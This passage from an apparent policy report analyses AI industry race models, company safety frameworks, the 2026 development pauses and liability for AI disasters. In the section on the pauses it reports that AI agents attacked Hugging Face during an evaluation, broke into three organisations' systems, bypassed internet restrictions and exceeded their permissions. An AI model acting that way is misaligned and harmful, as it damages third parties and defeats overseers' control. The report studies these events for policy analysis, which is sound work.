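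An example with invented numbers shows how this can become a race to the bottom. Suppose that early release brings an expected loss of 3 and that beta tests are perfect, so there is nothing to learn from releasing early. The two companies' products have the same faults, and there is an 80% chance that both are safe. If they are, the companies later share profits of 20. Each gets 10 if they release together, but if one goes first, it gets 14 and the other gets 6. Going first therefore raises a company's expected profit by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is more than the loss of 3. Waiting while the rival goes first lowers it by the same 3.2, so both release early. They split the market equally, and each is 3 worse off than if both had waited.

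If the products' faults were unrelated, both would be safe only 64% of the time. Going first would bring an expected gain of 2.56, and neither company would hurry. Similar technology therefore makes premature release more likely, because a company gains from beating a rival only if the rival's product also works.

Poor beta tests can instead lead companies to delay release. If the products have the same faults, a rival's release is a better test than any private one, and the waiting company learns from the rival's accident without suffering one itself. Choi and colleagues show that one or both companies may then hold back even when they would earn more in total if both released early. Free riding on a rival's willingness to take risks is thus another reason to withhold a model, besides caution, advantage and concealment.

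In the general model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies first release it too early, then too late, and finally not at all in the first period. They would also hold back in that last case if they cooperated. In some cases there is more than one equilibrium, and each company releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

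They also calculate how much liability a company should bear. With a single company, private and social incentives agree when the company's share of the harm equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' benefit. If a safe product brings the company 30 in profit and its customers 60 in benefits, the company receives a third of the total. If an unsafe product does 300 in harm, the company should therefore be liable for a third of that, or 100. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

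With two companies, this rule gives them the right incentives as a group, but it is not enough because each still gains by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation when a regulator can't reduce the advantage of going first. Their model also covers only harms that end when a company withdraws its product. A company cannot recall an AI model once anyone can download it, and learning from an accident is little use if the accident is a global catastrophe.

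### When a leader can afford to pause

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible development. There is no danger while the more capable company's technology does not exceed the level current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits.

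If the companies are tied and one pauses while the other races, the pause does not reduce the danger, because the racing company soon sets the frontier. A company with a lead has some control over the danger, because while it pauses, safety knowledge improves and its rival can catch up without adding to the danger. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the follower always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Companies that are tied at the safe level advance together at the rate that safety improves.

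Keeping pace with safety can be profitable even for companies that care only about money. Suppose that racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge improves at 60% of full racing speed. Keeping pace with safety then gives 6% growth, four percentage points less than racing. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever the companies are above the safe level, both do better by keeping pace once that risk exceeds 4% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, the threshold is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress, *α* is how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how much its rival's progress lowers them.

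Fudenberg and Koh prove that the outcome depends on the level of risk:

- When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and companies tied at the safe level can't sustain a permanent slower pace under strategies that depend only on their current positions.
- When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not.

In the middle range of risk, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A credible joint announcement might therefore be enough to slow both companies down, without a regulator to punish violations. At low risk, an announcement would not be enough, because each company would still profit from speeding up.

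Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pausing easier to sustain. During a pause, capabilities above the safe level remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up. If tied companies are too far above that level, they race even in the pacing profile, because a pause would take too long to benefit them. Companies in the model therefore have more reason to slow down early than after their capabilities are far above the safe level.

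The arrangement is weaker when companies can hide their capabilities. In one version of the model, each company's progress becomes visible only after a fixed delay, when it deploys its system. If the delay is six months, a company that stops pacing can race for six months before its rival notices and responds. A longer delay allows a larger secret lead and so increases the temptation to abandon pacing, which is moral hazard in the strict sense. Fudenberg and Koh may underestimate the problem, because hidden systems in their model create no danger until deployment, whereas a company could use a dangerous system internally for months.

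Other assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's model make pausing look harder than it might be. The companies count a disaster only as lost profit, and they would find restraint easier if they also cared about anyone else's losses. But neither company can speed up safety research, so the model leaves out who would pay for the progress both are waiting for. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, although the players in their model are companies.

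### How much racing could add to the risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of the racing effect from the time an AI system can automate machine learning engineering until one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. It chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and the rest serves customers. Since the safety share is fixed, speed is dangerous in this model mainly because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

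*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports the following results.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
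| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

To see why the companies race, consider how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a company accepts it. The model measures this by cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together. With *N* companies, the required reduction is

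*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule would accept the month for a reduction of only *r*, because slowing everyone equally leaves the chances of winning unchanged. With three companies, the calibrated requirement is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the danger that each company imposes on the others for 0.5 points, and the contest for 7.5 points.

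The contest and the danger to others reinforce each other, so the contest's share of the improvement depends on which is addressed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average over the two orders is 65%. In this model, making companies bear the full risk of their actions would therefore help a great deal, even with the prize still in place.

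The formula for the required reduction is a theorem, but the months and probabilities depend on the calibration. The 18-month race, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. The value of *κ* was set so that the racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on research. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, removing the contest would account for 69% of the improvement when done first, and 44% when averaged over the two orders. If that chance were below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* would produce the assumed race.

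The common rule is also extreme, since using 0.06% of computing power for capability research is close to stopping it. The calculation leaves out what the public would gain or lose from the delay. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is easier to imagine as a policy, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The same calibration suggests that safety budgets alone may not solve the problem. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. But the companies would trade part of the added safety for speed, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues found similar risk compensation between states.

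Restraint by one company also achieves less here than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of commitment suggests. When one of three companies slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than three times what each company would keep without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The calibration sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown has no effect on the rivals. A larger one slows them, but only part of the way.

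A more surprising result is that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI systems more capable, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. A government worried about a rival country would therefore have a reason to oppose the openness that could slow its own companies down.

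### An experimental race between pairs of participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant to develop a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

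The choices also earned players money in the experiment's currency. When both players chose Safe, each earned 1, and when both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, or the two split the prize if they were level.

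A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would choose Unsafe less often than people facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

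The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race where both players would otherwise choose Safe throughout and receive 59 each, a player who chooses Unsafe once, in the last round, wins outright and earns 110.4 if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. With a maximum of 60%, it is about 103. Players who took only occasional risks therefore had little reason to act differently under the two maximums, although players who chose Unsafe every time had a strong reason to.

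Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made after the first round. The clearest pattern involved the opponent's previous move. In their fullest analysis, players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002). If their chance of choosing Unsafe would otherwise have been 50%, it would be about 65%.

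The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's first move, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own last move. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play (the coefficients add up to +0.17).

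These later analyses were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they do not establish what caused the choices. An opponent who often chooses Unsafe also pulls ahead, so it is difficult to tell retaliation from fear of losing. No group played without a rival, so the experiment can show how people behaved within a race but not how much the race changed their behaviour.

The experiment did not test moral hazard either, because players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI company might therefore be less careful than these participants, although it also has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider.

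### Whether customers reward safer companies

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even when they compete. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out how these reasons apply to AI. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or choose a rival's. An accident can damage the company's reputation, bring lawsuits and lead to burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore value safety for the sake of profit.

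The models above mostly leave out customers' demand for safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, revenue from customers does not affect the companies' choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend on how capable each company is, and customers do not pay more for a safer system. The models therefore can't be used to refute the argument that customers reward safety, and they probably exaggerate the incentive to race wherever customers can recognise a safer product.

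Askell and colleagues also doubt that going first is always valuable. A later company can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They add that AI development may have no finishing line. If so, losing the lead for a few months would matter less than in models with a single prize.

But customers can reward only the safety they can judge. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Unsafe products can also hurt people who are not customers. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Markets therefore reward everyday reliability more than precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people other than the customers.

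Liability could fill part of this gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could discourage unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue. The same failure of control could cause either a limited disaster or a total one, and a company can't tell in advance which it would be. The prospect of paying for a limited disaster would therefore make the company more careful about both. This works only if the company expects to pay and a limited disaster is likely enough to matter compared with the prize for winning the race.

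Companies may also care about safety for reasons other than profit. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run, invest in and work for AI companies care about the effects of their products, which usually favours caution. They assume that companies seek only profit in order to examine a bad case, but warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to care only about winning has more reason to race.

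## Company safety rules that depend on rivals, and the pauses of 2026

In their safety frameworks, some AI companies promise precautions that depend on how careful their rivals are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. A few governments have begun to require such documents, and OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union. But most of the companies' promises are still voluntary, and the companies can usually rewrite them.

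### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy consisted of if-then rules. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to guard against misuse and against criminals stealing the model. If a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to need stricter safeguards, which it had not yet defined. To keep this commitment, a company that could not build the safeguards in time would have to pause.

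The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

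Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and no longer contains the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in the first group but moved security strong enough to stop well-resourced state hackers into the second.

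Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic originally defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
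- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither duty applies when Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak. This is a dangerous position in many of the race models, because a small gain in speed can decide who wins. The duties also don't apply when Anthropic doesn't know how its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. The condition about every competitor's safeguards is especially hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close competitors and was 90% sure, independently, that each had adequate safeguards,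 it would be only 66% sure that all four did.

The duty to delay when in the lead resembles the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which the leading company pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Companies that are level can also hold back together in their model, and each needs to see only that the other has slowed down. Anthropic asks for evidence that its competitors' models are safe, which is much harder for an outsider to get.

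Anthropic has since softened the new policy slightly. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither duty applies. The company still makes the decision, but the wording at least shows employees and the public that they can ask for a pause without asking the company to break its own rules.

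### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

OpenAI's rules start from stricter requirements and allow the company to lower them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that significantly increases existing risks of such harm has "High" capability, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that creates a new kind of threat has "Critical" capability, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

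OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 announcement of its safety rules, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

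These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's old footnote as Williams and Freund describe it, but they have a weakness that no single company can fix. Suppose five companies have the same rule, and each finds that relaxing its safeguards would add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster. Each could reasonably decide that one point was not a meaningful increase, but together they would add five. Staying safer than the rival doesn't help much either if the rival has almost no safeguards, since a company could then drop most of its own and still be safer.

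Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after OpenAI announced it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a harsher conclusion about the whole document in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A written rule can still influence staff and board members even if it guarantees nothing, because it gives them something to hold the leadership to.

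Google DeepMind's condition is broader and vaguer than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that some safeguards do much less for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't list conditions for relaxing a safeguard.

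The three companies also differ in who makes the decision and what outsiders find out about it.

| Company | Who decides | What it undertakes to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if an argument about rivals plays a major role. | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions, and a list of safety goals |
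| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Reports on capabilities and safeguards with each launch, and an acknowledgement if it relaxes a requirement because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | Information for governments, where useful, if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not mitigated |

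Anthropic has the most specific check on arguments about rivals. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the claim that other developers would create much of the danger anyway. In such cases, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public. These requirements are useful because a company under commercial pressure will find that claim tempting.

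But most of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Since April, the Trust can request a review in other cases. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also reports some past lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late and others that lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the lapses minor, and they may have been, but outsiders know about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

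### Why Anthropic dropped the promise, and what critics answered

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on the whole industry. If careful companies stopped, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet occurred.

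Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also said that the government was paying more attention to competitiveness than to safety, and that no company could provide some of the safeguards future models might need on its own. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

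The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is moral hazard in measurement, since the company that runs the test also bears the consequences of a bad result. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Despite this ambiguity, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

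In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments it finds reasonable, but he preferred an open change to quietly breaking the promise later. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so directly, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

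Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that a company which kept the promise but relied on the exception would have a reason to understate its own effect on overall risk. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. They also argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

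Much of the disagreement depends on whether a pause by one company would influence the others. If it would not, Anthropic would lose its position and the danger would hardly change. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted governments to act, which a Risk Report will probably not do. The race models differ on how rivals respond. Restraint by one company slows its rivals in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model but may not in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

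A company's public statement that it will be less careful if others are careless is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to moral hazard, because the statement itself is not hidden action. Moral hazard arises when the company judges its rivals' safeguards, and its own, on evidence that nobody else can check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, went beyond the limits of their tests or training. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

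The pauses that followed covered different things and lasted for different periods.

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stronger controls. | It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind. | The pause lasted two weeks. The large run started again on 28 August. |
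| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. | The pause in the training environments lasted several weeks. |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. | No restart had been reported by 7 October. |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. | No new release date had been reported by 7 October. |

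Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it does a task well, and a training environment is the simulated setting where it attempts those tasks. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both pauses were partial, and neither company said it had stopped developing AI. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after announcing its pause.

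OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts could be true, since a company may tolerate one failure but stop after several. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

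OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Other companies do not appear to have followed OpenAI in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in mid-September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Rivals may also have made unannounced changes. A company whose agents had not escaped might reasonably have thought its existing controls were enough.

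The frameworks did not predict these events well. Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay required its pause, because the company had not announced that any model was highly capable. It paused using discretion it had reserved. OpenAI did not publicly invoke its exception for careless rivals, although competitors were still releasing models.

OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities is harder to assess. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing it. The framework permits this if OpenAI has first specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced requests for help with hacking, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard and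 decided that it had met it, and Axios had reported in August that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

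More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with a narrower request. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of frontier AI development. They could therefore disagree about when or how much to slow down and still want governments to have a way to do it.

Executives who are racing can sincerely want everyone to slow down. As an article in Financial Express points out, six more months of safety testing would not put a company at a disadvantage if the same rule applied to all of them. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh offer a less generous explanation, that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The same testing requirement might reduce the danger and also keep out smaller competitors that can't afford it.

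Embedded evaluators would address hidden action more directly than the other proposals. An evaluator inside a company could see models before release and check that training had stopped during a pause. Evaluators could also shorten the delay before rivals learn of hidden progress, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To do that, they would need permission to report what they see to someone outside the company, and they would need to keep their access after an unwelcome report. By early October, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly known to have an embedded evaluator at work under these pledges.

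### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

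Because the companies signed together, each has some assurance that others are paying for audits too, which a promise made by one company alone would not provide. But the accord lacks Holmstrom's remedy for teams, an outside party that collects penalties. A company that chose a lenient auditor would save money, and the other signatories might not find out.

Much therefore depends on who can serve as an auditor. Anthropic's own policy is one example of what a strict standard could require. Its outside reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not get all their income from Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. But Anthropic selects the reviewers itself, with the Trust's approval.

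Board committees have a similar limitation. OpenAI already had one overseeing its safety decisions before the July incident. A committee can make it harder for executives to ignore a warning, but its members are also responsible for the company's commercial success and rely mostly on what staff tell them.

Little had visibly changed a week after the signing. Trump had said that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The companies had not had time for a meaningful audit. Trump had also promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, so the administration probably does not want the accord to slow development much.

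### Do the pauses count against the race models?

The pauses are compatible with most of the models, in which companies choose less safety than would be best for everyone but may still show some caution. They contradict the stronger claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue, which few of the models imply. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of three racing companies accepts a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%. For a two-week pause, the required reduction is only about 4%. After an attack by its own agents, a company might well expect fixing its controls to reduce the hazard by that much.

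In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high enough risk makes restraint profitable even for companies that care only about money. The incidents may have convinced OpenAI and Anthropic that the risk was higher than they had thought. But in that model all the companies share the risk, so news about it should affect them all. The companies' AI systems use similar technology, so OpenAI's difficulties were probably informative about other companies' agents too. If the danger to everyone had been the main reason for stopping, one might have expected more companies to stop.

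The pattern better fits companies responding to their own losses. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents involving their own agents, and they mainly paused the kinds of work in which such incidents happen. By then the incidents threatened their reputations and had drawn politicians' attention. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, confirmed an investigation of several AI companies at the end of that month, although Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A company that can't control its agents during training also risks damage to its own systems and can't fully trust its test results.

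This would not make the pauses insincere, and it supports the theory of moral hazard more than it undermines it. Under the theory, companies should take more care when they would bear more of the loss themselves. By the same reasoning, the pauses are weak evidence of how the companies would act on a danger that had not yet embarrassed anyone, or one that would harm almost only outsiders.

The evidence is too limited to rule out other motives. It covers only two companies over a few months, which is not enough for a proper comparison, and safety staff at both companies may have been pressing for stronger controls all along. OpenAI also allowed outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, to investigate the July attack and publish their findings. A company concerned only with limiting its own losses might have preferred to keep them out.

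Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the most expensive decision, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while competitors were launching new models. But customers would have had reason of their own to avoid a model that exceeds its permissions, since they might give it access to their files and accounts. Askell and colleagues' argument that markets reward safety works best for faults like this one, which buyers can notice for themselves.

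OpenAI's September pause is a harder test than the one in August. It covers more of the company's work, and OpenAI has tied the end of the pause to new safeguards instead of a date. Each week it lasts gives competitors more time to get ahead, while the incidents that prompted it get less news coverage.

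## Who pays for an AI disaster

OpenAI and Anthropic both survived the incidents that led them to pause. A larger accident could cost more than the responsible company could pay. Under limited liability, its owners would then lose their investment, but courts could not ordinarily take their other property, so the victims would bear the remaining cost.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and the company responsible could pay at most $100 billion. A $2 billion safety programme would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. This would reduce society's expected loss by $10 billion but the company's by only $1 billion, so the company would not fund it. The company would break even only if the disaster would cost it $200 billion. If the law capped its liability at $10 billion, the programme would reduce its expected loss by just $100 million.

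Limited liability weakens the incentive for care most when the potential damage is largest. The same company would pay the whole bill for a 50-billion-dollar accident, so it has every financial reason to prevent one. But it has no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than an equally likely one costing 100 billion.

The result also depends on how much the owners could lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If a disaster were certain to destroy all of that value, the programme would be worth $12.5 billion to the owners, and they would buy it even if no victim could sue.

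But that valuation rests on expected future profits, which victims could not collect. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion. With liability capped at 10 billion, the company would probably survive, and its owners would then keep much of its value. A cap can therefore remove the threat of bankruptcy as well as most of the liability.

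### The dispute over a federal backstop

The best-known dispute over public support for an AI company concerned its debts. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a "backstop" would help finance the company's chips. In remarks quoted by KION, she said it "can really drop the cost of the financing" and would let a company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop.

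Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that the word had "muddied the point". ITPro quotes her as saying she meant that building industrial capacity requires both the private sector and the government to play their part.

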